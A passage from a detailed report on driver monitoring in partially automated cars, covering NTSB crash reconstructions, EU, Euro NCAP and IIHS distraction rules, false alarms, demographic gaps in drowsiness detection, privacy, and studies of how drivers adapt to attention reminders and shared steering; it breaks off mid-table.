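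The car sounded two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after the driver had looked away for at least five continuous seconds. The Honda came into view about 12 seconds before impact, so his second long look away covered roughly the first four seconds in which he could have seen it. When Ford spoke to him two weeks later, he did not recall any alerts.

An alternative is a rule that adds up short looks away from the road. Under Euro NCAP's version, a driver counts as distracted after looking away for a total of 10 seconds within 30. The NTSB estimated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which would be well over that limit. It seems to have reached this by adding the final four seconds to two earlier looks of five to eight seconds each. But the first alert sounded 29 seconds before impact, so only about one second of the look that triggered it falls within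 the last 30. The record supports a total of about 10 to 13 seconds, plus any time he kept looking away after the alerts.

The rule would probably still have fired. The two long looks fell within about 26 seconds of each other and lasted at least 10 seconds in total, so a simple count would have reached the limit by the second alert and stayed at or above it until impact. However, if a long enough look at the road reset the count, the result would depend on what the driver did between the alerts, which the car did not record in enough detail.

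| Rule | Up to 8 seconds before impact | Last 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s away, reset by 0.2 s on the road (Ford's rule) | Alerts at 29 s and 8 s | Silent |
| 3 s away, with the same reset | The same alerts, at least 2 s earlier | Silent |
| 10 s away in any 30 s, no reset | Limit reached by 8 s | Still over the limit |
| 10 s away in any 30 s, reset by 2 s on the road | Unknown | Unknown |

Counting short looks would therefore have helped mainly after the second alert. Ford's system treated the driver as attentive again as soon as he glanced up. A system that still counted him as distracted could have kept warning him or started to slow the car. After the second alert, he had about six seconds to start braking and still stop in time.

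The reset can undermine this kind of rule too. Without a reset, the count reaches its limit if the driver looks away more than a third of the time. The NTSB reports that Euro NCAP requires a two-second look at the road to reset the count. A driver could then look away for 9.9 seconds in four short looks, with 0.2 seconds on the road between them, and clear the count by watching the road for two seconds. A driver who repeated this pattern would look away 79% of the time. Designers can prevent this by letting the count fall gradually while the driver watches the road, instead of dropping it to zero.

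The driver in the San Antonio crash looked up three times in five seconds and did not respond. This shows a weakness in the glance calculation used earlier for field studies, which assumed that a driver notices the hazard as soon as she looks up. An assessor who uses that calculation should count a very short look at the road as part of the look away. How short is a matter of judgement, but 0.4 seconds was too short here.

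### Philadelphia and the phone

In the Philadelphia crash, the monitoring system gave the driver one alert 26 seconds before impact and recorded her eyes back on the road three seconds later. It recorded her gaze as on the road for all of the last five seconds, so she counted as attentive under Ford's rule and all of the stricter ones above.

To find out how that could happen, NTSB investigators put another driver in the same model of car, matched his posture to hers and had him look at a phone in his line of sight to the road. The system classified his gaze as on the windscreen every time. When he looked at points just below the windscreen, it correctly classified his gaze as off the road. The system measured the direction of his gaze accurately but could not tell whether he was looking at the phone or the road behind it.

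A stricter timer would not fix this, because the timer never starts. The car needs another sign of phone use, such as the position of the driver's hands or a phone in the camera's view. The only picture the Philadelphia car saved showed part of an object in the driver's hand. Assessors should test phone use separately, with the phone in many positions, rather than assume that accurate gaze tracking covers it.

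The driver had also been drinking, which Ford's camera system is not designed to detect, and the system does not detect drowsiness either. A separate Ford feature looks for signs of drowsiness in how the driver's steering varies, so it doesn't work when lane centring is on. A carmaker that relies on steering to detect tired drivers therefore needs another method for Level 2 driving.

### What the current tests require

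The European Union legally requires distraction warnings, Euro NCAP and IIHS rate cars for consumers, and the NTSB can only make recommendations. The table compares what each asks for.

| | Status | Looking away | Phone use |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Law for new models from July 2024 and all new cars from July 2026 | Warning after 3.5 s at 50 km/h or more, or 6 s from 20 km/h | No separate test |
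| Euro NCAP | Rating scheme in use since January 2026 | Warning after one look of 3 to 4 s, or 10 s in total within 30 s | Separate tests with the phone in several positions |
| IIHS | Rating scheme with a protocol published in March 2024 | Tests the accuracy of eye and head tracking | Tests with an object that represents a phone |
| NTSB | Recommendations from March 2026 | Warnings for accumulated short looks, with no figures | Monitoring should tell a phone in the line of sight from the road |

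#### The EU's legal minimum

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) apply the 3.5-second limit only to looking at a zone more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level, excluding the area around the windscreen and windows. The limit does not cover looking out of a side window or at a screen mounted high on the dashboard, unless the carmaker chooses to include these areas. The car may take another 1.5 seconds to warn the driver in difficult conditions that the carmaker has declared in advance.

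The rule doesn't limit repeated short looks. A brief look out of the zone and back must not reset the timer, but the carmaker decides what counts as brief and can set the threshold as low as 0.05 seconds. A car that reset its timer after 0.2 seconds, as Ford's does, could therefore comply with this requirement.

The warning is allowed to switch itself off while a Level 2 system is steering and controlling the car's speed, as long as that system has "an appropriate driver monitoring system". These technical requirements do not set a time limit that a monitoring system must meet to count as "appropriate". EU approval therefore does not guarantee that a driver using partial automation will get a warning after 3.5 seconds. The driver can also switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

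The EU's approach is spreading. The UK government has published a summary of the thresholds, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a United Nations regulation, adopted in March 2026, that is based on the EU rule.

#### Euro NCAP's ratings

Euro NCAP asks for more, but a carmaker can choose to forgo the points. The July 2026 version of its protocol keeps the distraction thresholds of the *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2025), published that October. Driver monitoring is worth up to 25 points, 15 for detecting distraction and phone use and 10 for detecting impairment, sleep and unresponsive drivers. The system must be on at the start of every journey, and the driver must not be able to switch it off with a single push of a button or make it less sensitive.

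Warnings earn only part of the points. To earn the rest, the car has to change how its safety systems behave when the driver is distracted. For example, the collision warning or emergency braking must act at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. For a car travelling at 80 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared, starting 0.2 seconds earlier can mean just stopping in time instead of hitting a stationary vehicle at about 28 km/h. Acting earlier helps only if the car detects the vehicle.

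If a system offers both warnings and interventions, the carmaker may let the driver silence further distraction warnings for the rest of the journey by acknowledging the first one. This concession weakens the scheme, so a buyer should ask whether the car allows it and whether it also applies when partial automation is on.

The main monitoring tests do not examine Level 2 driving. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) lets laboratories hold the car's speed with a speed limiter or ordinary cruise control, but rules out adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Buyers can find a separate grading for Level 2 systems in Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026). It gives 25 points for driver monitoring, 5 for checking the driver's hands and 20 for detecting distraction.

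A partially automated car must get at least half of those 25 points to earn any points for driver monitoring in its star rating. A car that checked only the driver's hands could get at most 5, so it would fail. The grading also caps the credit for assistance at the score for driver engagement, so a carmaker that improves its steering gains nothing in that part of the grade unless it also keeps drivers engaged.

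#### IIHS and the NTSB

The IIHS ratings cover the whole set of safeguards in a partial automation system. The tests examine eye and head tracking, whether the system detects a driver holding a phone-like object, and how easily a driver can fool its check for hands on the wheel. In the first round, in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, two marginal and one acceptable. Carmakers can change monitoring through software updates, so these results apply only to the versions tested, and buyers should check the rating for the current model.

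Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, also rates these systems. The NTSB notes that Consumer Reports and IIHS have reached different conclusions about some of the same cars. Because an overall grade combines many features, someone buying company cars would learn more from the separate results for distraction and phone use.

The United States has no performance standard for driver monitoring. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems and that Ford improve its own monitoring. In both cases, it wants systems to warn drivers when short looks away from the road add up, to distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and to give alerts soon enough to keep looks away short. The NTSB did not set thresholds, so designers who want to meet these recommendations now could start with Euro NCAP's figures.

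### False alarms and missed detections

A stricter rule catches more distraction but also produces more false alarms. Because drivers are attentive most of the time, even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a system judges the driver every 30 seconds, or 120 times an hour, and the driver is inattentive on six of those occasions. If the system detects 95% of the inattention and wrongly flags 5% of the attentive periods, it will give about 5.7 correct alerts and 5.7 false ones. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of the attentive periods, it would give about one false alert an hour.

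A carmaker's detection rate is of little use alone, since a system that sounded constantly would detect everything. Euro NCAP requires carmakers to report the detection rate for each driver state. Its test drivers also note irrelevant warnings during a drive on public roads, and Euro NCAP can withhold points if the problems are serious. The EU rule requires carmakers to minimise false alarms in real driving but gives no figure. An assessor should ask for the number of false alarms per hour on ordinary journeys.

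Drivers' complaints are a poor substitute for that figure. Cox and colleagues surveyed 3,475 Subaru owners about DriverFocus. Of the drivers who used it, 97% had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and 28% had received ten or more. Of the owners who described alerts they thought were wrong, 52% said they had been changing lanes. Subaru suspends the warnings while the turn signal is on, so some of these drivers may not have been signalling.

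Another 37% said they had been looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls. These alerts were probably correct, since the system is meant to detect that kind of distraction. The San Antonio driver was doing the same thing. A carmaker that relaxed its system until owners stopped complaining might remove the alerts they most needed.

To measure missed detections, researchers have to compare the system's decisions with hand-coded video, because drivers can report only the misses they notice. A driver who does not realise how long she has been looking away will not notice that no alert sounded. Cox and colleagues describe the rate of missed detections as low, and only 9% of the Subaru drivers surveyed thought the system had failed to alert them when it could have. This figure leaves out unnoticed misses. The survey also had a response rate of 1.7%, and most respondents were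 men and over 60.

### Drivers the camera sees less well

A driver-monitoring camera may work well for most drivers but badly for some. In November 2026, the EU-funded ALFIE project described an audit of six models that detect drowsiness from images of drivers. ALFIE's *Who does drowsiness detection protect?* reports tests on about 2,000 images, half of them of drowsy drivers. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100 with F1, which falls when a model misses drowsy drivers or flags alert ones. For every model, the ethnic groups with the best and worst scores were 27 to 42 points apart. African and Middle Eastern drivers were most often among those with the worst results.

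One drowsiness-detection model missed 31% of drowsy women but only 15% of drowsy men, a difference that its overall accuracy did not show. The researchers tested each model on full images and on cropped faces, for a total of 12 combinations. The models did significantly worse for people with glasses in nine combinations, and significantly better for drivers with beards in nine. Beards do not make tiredness easier to see, so the models had probably learned irrelevant patterns from their training images.

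The audit tested five publicly available models and one of the researchers' own, not systems from production cars. Two of the public models did little better than guessing, and all six detected drowsiness rather than gaze direction. The audit cannot show how large the gaps between groups are in any car on sale, but it does show that an average can hide them, which is reason enough to ask a carmaker for results by group.

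The official tests differ widely in the range of drivers they cover. Under the EU rule, a spot check can use a single test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat, mask or facial hair. Euro NCAP requires carmakers to show that their systems work for men and women aged from 16–18 to 80, for the full range of skin tones and for a wide range of heights and eye openings. The systems must also work with clear glasses, beards and face masks. If the driver has dark sunglasses, a hat or a fringe over the eyes, the system may stop working, but the car must alert the driver within ten seconds.

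Much of Euro NCAP's evidence comes from the carmaker's own documents. Its laboratories check a sample, using about half of the places a driver might look and one randomly chosen accessory, such as a pair of glasses, for each test. The test drivers also move their eyes and heads on cue, which is tidier than real distraction. A manufacturer that wants to know how its system performs in use could go further:

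1. Film drivers of the car on their normal journeys, and have people code where they look.
2. Run those glances through each rule under consideration. For each rule, count the false alerts per hour and the dangerous glance patterns it misses.
3. Report the results separately for drivers with and without glasses, for men and women, and for different skin tones, by day and by night. As in takeover tests, a group needs 59 people with no failures to show that the failure rate is probably below 5%.
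4. Block the camera's view. Check what the car tells the driver and whether it still allows hands-free driving.
5. Repeat the second step whenever an update changes the software, using the same recordings.

Once the recordings exist, the second step takes little work, because the team can test hundreds of rules without putting another driver on the road. The recordings cannot show how drivers would respond to alerts they never received, so the team still needs to test the most promising rules in a car.

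### Privacy and crash records

A camera that films the driver's face throughout a journey could reveal far more than inattention. The European Commission's rule forbids the distraction warning from using biometric data to identify anyone in the car, and requires the system to work in a closed loop and keep only the data it needs. Subaru's DriverFocus, in contrast, also uses its monitoring camera to recognise registered drivers and adjust their seats and mirrors. The monitoring works for unregistered drivers too, which shows that a system can check where drivers are looking without identifying them.

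Crash investigators want more data from driver monitoring systems. The San Antonio car's monitoring module stored only the last five seconds before impact, and Ford needed a special tool from its supplier to read them. Data the car had sent to Ford showed the two earlier alerts, but not whether they came after five seconds of looking away or eight. This is partly why nobody can say exactly what a different rule would have done. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require cars with Level 2 systems to record driver alerts and monitoring faults.

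Much of this conflict would disappear if cars stored gaze zones and alerts instead of pictures. A list of zones and times was enough to reconstruct the San Antonio driver's last five seconds, and it reveals little else about him. A minute of such data before a crash would have answered the question about the 30-second count. The Philadelphia case is harder, because the gaze data were misleading and the only direct sign of a phone was in the picture. A carmaker could reasonably keep one or two pictures from just before a crash if it tells owners and limits who can see them.

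### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Gaze-based rules cannot detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. The NTSB distinguishes deliberate misuse, such as texting, from unintentional disengagement, such as mind-wandering when there is too little to hold the driver's attention. A monitoring system that stops drivers from using their phones may therefore leave some of them looking at the road without paying attention to it.

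The same limit applies to drivers who are paying attention but expect the car to act. Almost any gaze rule would have rated the drivers who crashed near Gothenburg as attentive just before the crash, because nearly all of them were watching the road. But most of them had looked at the road relatively little during the previous half hour, so measuring gaze over many minutes might identify some at-risk drivers whom a 30-second measure would miss. Nobody has shown that it would do so reliably.

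The EU rule allows carmakers to add warnings for cognitive distraction (when a driver's mind is not on the driving) but does not specify how to detect it. Until someone can detect it, a good monitoring score means only that drivers will probably have their eyes on the road when something goes wrong. Assessors still have to surprise drivers with a hazard to find out whether they will also act.

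## Checking whether monitoring changes what drivers do

A monitoring system can detect inattention accurately and still leave the driver no readier for a hazard. To find out whether it changes what drivers do, an assessor has to keep four outcomes apart:

1. Drivers answer the alert, for instance by nudging the wheel.
2. Drivers look at the road more, including when there is no alert.
3. Drivers respond better to a hazard.
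4. Drivers judge their own readiness more accurately.

Answering alerts, watching the road, responding to a hazard and judging one's own ability are separate outcomes, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. A driver can nudge the wheel while reading, and some of the drivers near Gothenburg watched an obstacle without acting. A driver who responds well may still believe she reacts faster than she does, and look away for longer because of it. Answered alerts are probably the easiest outcome for a carmaker to count, but they are the weakest evidence of whether a driver would avoid a crash.

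### A month of Autopilot reminders

Mueller and colleagues followed 14 first-time Autopilot users for a month, producing the most detailed record of how drivers adapt to reminders. Each driver borrowed a 2020 Model 3 and had an hour and a half of training. At the time, Autopilot checked on drivers by measuring steering torque. If it detected too little, the central screen showed a small icon, a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did not respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the car added beeps. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed down and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

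The drivers covered 12,161 miles (19,600 km) with Autopilot on and got 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles. Of these, 98% ended at the silent first stage, after three seconds on average. Only 72 alerts escalated, 16 of them to a lockout. The table gives estimated rates for the alerts and raw counts for the lockouts.

| Week | First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
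|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the alert sequence and found "windows of opportunity" for other activities.

The fall in escalations is based on few events, with only nine in the last week. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts mostly reflects one person's driving. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver's hands were already on the wheel when the first alert appeared, so a lockout doesn't prove that the driver had let go.

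Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took an average of 2.6 seconds to put one back after an alert began, and this hardly changed over the month. But by the fourth week, they took both hands off again about 1.1 seconds sooner after the alert ended than they had in the first week. Mueller and colleagues also coded what drivers did in the ten seconds before and after each alert. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month, and the share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points.

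Answering an alert did not make drivers watch the road more, even briefly. They looked at the road for 77% of the ten seconds before a first-stage alert, 56% of the time during it and 74% of the ten seconds after it. The figure fell during the alert because drivers had to look away from the road to read it on the central screen.

By the fourth week, drivers spent 9 percentage points more of their time looking down or over their shoulders, but 8 points less looking at the screen. The total time they spent looking away around alerts therefore probably changed little. IIHS is only partly right when it summarises the study as showing that drivers looked away from the road more as they learned how the reminders worked.

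These results may not apply to camera systems. A torque alert prompts the driver to turn the wheel, so we have no particular reason to expect it to improve gaze, whereas a camera system can keep alerting until the driver looks up. The study also had no comparison group without reminders, so it cannot show whether Autopilot's reminders were better than none. About a third of the first-stage alerts had no usable gaze data, and the drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot.

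However, system warnings also became more frequent over six to eight weeks in the field study for the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, so the rise in alerts is not unique to Tesla.

### Why fewer escalations can mean better timing

Drivers who watch the road more will trigger fewer escalations, but so will drivers who have learned when to nudge the wheel. Suppose a car shows its first alert after 30 seconds without steering torque and escalates the alert 15 seconds later. The table gives invented results for three drivers.

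| Driver | First-stage alerts per hour | Escalations per hour | Time looking at the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the road with still hands, nudges 3 seconds after each alert begins | 109 | 0 | 95% |
| Reads messages, nudges 3 seconds after each alert begins | 109 | 0 | 40% |
| Reads messages, nudges every 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 40% |

Alert counts cannot distinguish an attentive driver from one who reads until the icon appears and then responds. A driver who nudges the wheel every 20 seconds is just as distracted but has no alerts on record. IIHS's president, David Harkey, makes the same point about drivers who learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

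The Autopilot data fit this explanation. Escalations became much rarer, but the time drivers spent with an alert showing rose slightly, from about 970 seconds per 1,000 miles in the first week to about 1,040 in the fourth. These totals are the estimated alert rates multiplied by the estimated alert durations.

Escalations are still somewhat informative. In the Autopilot study, each additional 10 percentage points of time spent on activities unrelated to driving raised the odds of an escalation by 9%, although this estimate is based on only 30 escalations. A driver who responds within three seconds has also noticed something that a driver who takes 20 seconds has missed. Several short lapses are probably safer than a single long one if the driver looks properly at the road in between.

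Mueller and colleagues are fairly hopeful, because drivers who can learn the timing of a lenient system can presumably learn that of a stricter one. They suggest starting alerts earlier, escalating faster and taking account of how often a driver has already needed reminding on the same trip, though they say this needs testing. A carmaker that tries this should sample moments at random from whole journeys and have people code where the driver is looking. The improvement is real if escalations fall and drivers also look at the road more in those samples.

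### Experiments with a comparison group

Camera systems intervene sooner than torque systems. AAA's *Driver Monitoring Fact Sheet* (2022) reports that they alerted drivers about 50 seconds earlier on average, or nearly 1.5 km earlier at 65 mph (105 km/h). The share of time drivers were engaged was also about five times as high with cameras. But the test conditions included drivers facing away from the road with their hands off the wheel, so the results are better evidence of how the cars respond to inattention than of how ordinary drivers adapt over months. AAA also found that drivers could deliberately defeat either kind of system. Some owners do this, so their alert records are a poor measure of their attention.

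#### Reminders in a simulator

The best evidence that reminders can improve responses comes from Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues' *Using Driver State Detection in Automated Vehicles* (2018). They put 24 people in a moving simulator for about 40 minutes and offered them extra pay for answering trivia questions on a tablet. Eight drivers got a "look forward" reminder after facing away from the road for about 30 seconds, and another eight got no reminders.

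Drivers with reminders faced the centre of the road 35% of the time, compared with 15% for those without. When the screens went blank, they correctly marked 80% of the surrounding traffic's positions from memory, compared with 73%, though this difference could be chance. Twice during the drive, the steering began to go wrong on a bend and the automation then switched off. Drivers with reminders put their hands on the wheel sooner and strayed less from the centre of the lane.

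These failures were sudden, but the car issued a takeover request with a loud beep, and the researchers timed responses from that request. They had also told drivers to do whatever felt safe while the automation was on, which is closer to a Level 3 role. 35% is still very little attention. The reminder's counter fell ten times as fast as it rose, so a driver who repeatedly looked away for ten seconds and back for one would never have triggered the reminder.

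The remaining eight drivers had no routine reminders, but if they were distracted, they got a "look forward" message three seconds before the takeover request. They tended to put their hands on the wheel earlier than drivers without the message, but did not steer significantly sooner. This design would not help with silent failures, because a car could not send the message before a failure it had not foreseen.

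#### Reminders before a silent lane drift

*The Effects of a Driver Monitoring System on Drivers' Trust, Satisfaction, and Performance* (Vasquez, 2015) tested a silent failure, using data from a larger NHTSA project. Fifty-six people each spent three one-hour sessions in a prototype Level 2 car on a test track, doing tasks on a tablet. The car prompted 18 of them after two seconds of inattention and 21 after seven seconds, and the other 17 got no prompts. In one session, the car drifted without warning and would leave its lane within about three seconds unless the driver intervened. The prompts stopped during the drift, so any benefit had to come from the attention that earlier prompts had encouraged.

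| Prompts | Looked up during the drift | Took the wheel | Car left the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 seconds | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| After 7 seconds | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| None | 41% | 35% | 100% |

In Vasquez's study, 80% of drivers with the seven-second prompts reacted, meaning only that they looked forward, compared with 41% of those without prompts. Vasquez reports that the prompted drivers were five times more likely to react, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and they were about twice as likely. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.3 to 24.6, so the true effect could be small or very large. The differences in taking the wheel and leaving the lane were not statistically significant, and most cars left the lane in every group.

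The results do not show that a strict two-second limit is worse than no prompts. The groups were small, and the reported 44% of drivers who looked up in the two-second group is probably an error, because the regression and the test statistic in the thesis both correspond to 9 of 16 drivers, or 56%. The results are still a good reason to reduce false alarms before tightening a limit. Drivers in the two-second group got about 223 prompts an hour, compared with 64 for the seven-second group, and roughly 44% of all prompts were false. People who hear that many false alarms may start to ignore them.

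#### Consequences for ignoring an alert

In *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving*, Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) tested 25 drivers in an advanced prototype and found that consequences for not responding substantially increased compliance with the car's cues and alerts. They also staged unexpected lane drifts, and having to hold the wheel helped, as noted earlier. The same design might not make drivers brake for a stopped vehicle.

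The Gothenburg experiments show that drivers can watch the road and still fail to avoid an obstacle. In the first experiment, which had no reminders, 11 of 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one did so for nearly 40 seconds. In the second, which had reminders and fuller instructions, none of the 16 drivers looked away for that long, yet five hit the garbage bag. Reminders were therefore not enough to prevent every crash, though they may have prevented some. The experiments can't settle this because the car in the first one braked by itself, so there is no crash rate without reminders for comparison.

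Researchers would need much larger groups to settle the question. If 28% of drivers crash without a new reminder design and 14% crash with it, a test needs about 130 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiments by Vasquez and by Gaspar and colleagues had between 8 and 21 drivers per group. Both are at least eight years old, so neither shows how drivers respond to a current production system.

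### What Subaru owners think of being monitored

Most of the newer evidence on cameras is about whether drivers accept them. In the September 2024 survey by Cox and colleagues, 87% of 3,475 Subaru owners said they drove with DriverFocus on every time or most times, and 70% wanted it on their next vehicle. Among those who used it at least occasionally, 64% agreed that it encouraged them to be a safer or better driver, and 63% agreed that it helped them avoid distractions. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) calls this acceptance "a bit surprising and very encouraging".

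The survey is encouraging for carmakers that fear complaints, but it is not evidence of safety because it did not measure where drivers looked or how they responded to hazards. DriverFocus works independently of the car's automation, so many of the owners' opinions probably concern driving without automation. The 19% who said an alert had helped them avoid a crash could not know whether they would have looked up in time without it. Their answers depended on judging their own readiness, which drivers may get wrong.

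Only 43% of users said they looked away from the road less with the system on. At least 21% therefore felt encouraged to drive more safely but did not report looking away less. They may have improved in some other way, such as by stopping when tired, or they may just feel safer.

Acceptance still matters, because a system that drivers switch off cannot help them. Owners who used DriverFocus sometimes or never were more likely than regular users to call the alerts annoying (67% versus 41%) and to say they came too soon (51% versus 26%). Cox and colleagues suspect that the people who get the most alerts are those who could benefit most. They suggest starting with a vibration and adding sound only after repeated lapses. This might keep more of these drivers from switching the system off, but a gentler first alert could be easier to ignore. A carmaker should test both effects together.

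### Does monitoring reassure drivers?

None of these studies compared drivers' forecasts of their own responses with what they then did.

| Study | Answering alerts | Looking at the road | Responding to a hazard | Judging own readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | Yes | Around alerts only | No | No |
| AAA | No | Time engaged | No | No |
| Gaspar and colleagues | No | Yes, from head direction | Failure with a takeover request | No |
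| Vasquez | No | During the drift only | Silent lane drift | No, trust in the car instead |
| Llaneras and colleagues | Yes | Attention to driving | Unexpected lane drift | No |
| Cox and colleagues | No | Drivers' own reports | Drivers' own reports | No |

Monitoring could itself add to drivers' false sense of security. A driver who knows the car will alert her when she is inattentive may take its silence as proof that she is attentive. The San Antonio driver's car was silent for the last five seconds before the crash, while he looked mostly at a screen. Drivers may also wait for an alert before they stop reading.

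The most direct support for this worry comes from an experiment on a different kind of alert. According to University of Toronto Engineering's *A false sense of security*, Dengbo He, Birsen Donmez and colleagues gave drivers a distracting task, with takeover prompts and information about the automation's capability either on or off. Drivers monitored the road much less when these features were on. Donmez warns that both the automation and its takeover requests can create "a false sense of security", particularly when they are usually reliable. But those prompts concerned the car's limits, not the driver's attention, and drivers have more reason to look away if they expect a warning before every failure than if they expect one only when they look away.

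The Autopilot drivers who let go of the wheel sooner after each alert may also have been using the alerts as a timer. They could equally have come to trust the steering more. There was no comparison group without reminders, so nobody can tell which explanation is right.

Vasquez found evidence against the worry. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers without prompts rated their trust in the automated system at 6.3 on average, compared with 5.5 for those with seven-second prompts and 5.3 for those with two-second prompts. Drivers with prompts were also less inclined to agree that they could rely on the system while doing something else. Frequent prompts may remind people that the car needs them. But the false alarms may have lowered trust by making the whole system seem unreliable, and if so, a more accurate camera would remove this benefit. Lower trust in the car also does not show that drivers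 were less overconfident in their own abilities.

The drivers in Gaspar and colleagues' experiment looked at the road more with reminders than without, so any reassurance the reminders gave was too weak to cancel their benefit over 40 minutes. That reassurance might grow over months. If a system cuts short 60% of the glances that would otherwise become dangerously long, drivers would have to start more than 2.5 times as many such glances to be worse off than without it. If the system catches only 20%, starting 1.25 times as many would cancel the benefit. Reassurance is therefore most dangerous when monitoring is weak and drivers believe it is strong.

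A carmaker could test whether monitoring reassures drivers by adding a third group to the forecast-and-surprise test. The first group would drive without monitoring and the second with working alerts. The third would be told the same things about the monitoring as the second, but get no alerts. If the third group forecasts faster responses than the first, looks away more and then responds later, being told about the monitoring has made those drivers overconfident. The second group's results would show whether working alerts make up for this. The carmaker should run the surprise on a closed track or in a simulator, because drivers in the third group would be relying on a safeguard they do not have.

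## Choosing measures beyond monitoring

Monitoring affects where drivers look, so it does little for a driver who watches an obstacle and waits for the car to brake. Designers can also keep drivers involved in the steering, warn them before the car might fail, teach them what to expect, or reduce the harm when they do not respond. Reducing harm depends least on what drivers believe about themselves. Teaching drivers the system's limits has had disappointing results, although it is perhaps the most obvious remedy.

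### Sharing the steering

Cooperative steering lets the driver move the car within its lane while lane centring stays on. A driver overtaking a lorry can edge away from it and still feel the system working through the wheel. In cars without cooperative steering, the same movement switches lane centring off. Cooperative steering therefore reduces the risk that an accidental nudge will leave nobody steering, which happened in 111 of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

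It may also keep drivers more engaged. In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. The owners watched videos, filmed from the driver's seat, of a car of their own make driving on an empty road and overtaking a pickup with a trailer. The pickup kept close to the lane line in one video and had been weaving in another. The table shows the share who said they would have no hands on the wheel.

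| System | Centring stays on while the driver steers | Allows hands-free driving | Empty road | Steady pickup | Weaving pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Yes | No | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Tesla Autopilot | No | No | 7% | 8% | 9% |
| Ford BlueCruise | Yes | Yes | 11% | 7% | 7% |
| GM Super Cruise | No | Yes | 9% | 10% | 11% |

After adjusting for how often they drove hands-free in general, Mueller and colleagues found that owners with cooperative systems were 40% less likely to say they would have no hands on the wheel beside the steady pickup, and 48% less likely beside the weaving one. The 95% intervals are wide (9% to 61% and 22% to 67%). The groups hardly differed on the empty road. Few owners of any make said they would have no hands on the wheel, so the unadjusted differences beside the pickups are only about 3.5 and 5 percentage points.

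The pattern holds for the two systems that allow hands-free driving and the two that do not, so hands-free driving does not explain it. But drivers who choose a Nissan may be more cautious than those who choose a Tesla. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Mueller suggests that drivers may be reluctant to steer if they then have to keep reactivating the system. However, most owners of all four makes believed that their system stayed on when they steered. If the design does affect drivers, it must do so through habit or the feel of the wheel rather than what they know about it.

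These are also stated intentions, and there is reason to doubt them. In the same survey, nearly a third of the owners said they drove with both hands off the wheel most or all of the time, yet only about 8% said they would do so on the empty road in the video. The comparison between systems may still hold if all owners understated their hands-off driving equally, but the percentages do not measure what owners do on the road. The closest evidence on observed behaviour is George and colleagues' simulator study, in which 24 drivers who knew that the car might fail reacted faster with shared steering. A carmaker could get better evidence by filming drivers' hands as they overtake lorries, with both versions of the software in the same car.

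In *The Rules of Engagement*, Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) argue that driver monitoring only reacts to what drivers do, and that the steering should encourage them to take part in the first place. Their earlier paper, *Preventing Driver Misuse with Proactive ADAS*, explains how. Most systems blend the driver's force on the wheel with the automation's, so centring strong enough to follow the lane well also resists the driver. Their design instead uses the driver's force to shift the steering's target position, so the car can follow the lane closely and still give way to the driver.

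In one version, the car stops centring itself when it is well placed in the lane and the driver applies no force. It starts again only when the driver steers, though a separate system still acts to prevent the car from leaving its lane.

Six people tried this design on a straight kilometre of road at 50 km/h. They put more effort into steering than with ordinary lane centring, but less than when driving manually. Fuchs and colleagues, who work for the steering manufacturer JTEKT, question whether cars with such designs need driver monitoring, but their test does not support dropping it. They had told the drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so the test could not show whether the design discourages letting go. They also measured steering rather than attention to traffic or response to a hazard.

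Many owners may not want to share the steering. In Mueller and colleagues' survey, between 66% and 76% of each make's owners preferred to let the system handle things, and only 13% to 18% preferred to be involved. People who thought they drove better than their system were more eager to be involved, like the confident operators in Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant. A campaign that persuaded drivers they were bad at driving could therefore make them leave more to the car. It would be safer to correct the narrower belief that they can take over quickly.

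### Asking the driver to watch before trouble starts

A monitoring request comes earlier than a takeover request. It prompts the driver to watch the road, but not to take control, as the car approaches a place where the driver might have to intervene.

*Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a simulator with 41 drivers, who played a game on a tablet while the car drove through a town at 50 km/h. Twelve seconds before each pedestrian crossing, a recorded voice asked them to monitor the road. If pedestrians stepped out, a takeover request came seven seconds after the voice, when the car was five seconds from hitting them. On another drive, the same drivers got only the takeover request. The table gives averages for the 38 drivers with usable data.

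| | Monitoring request first | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
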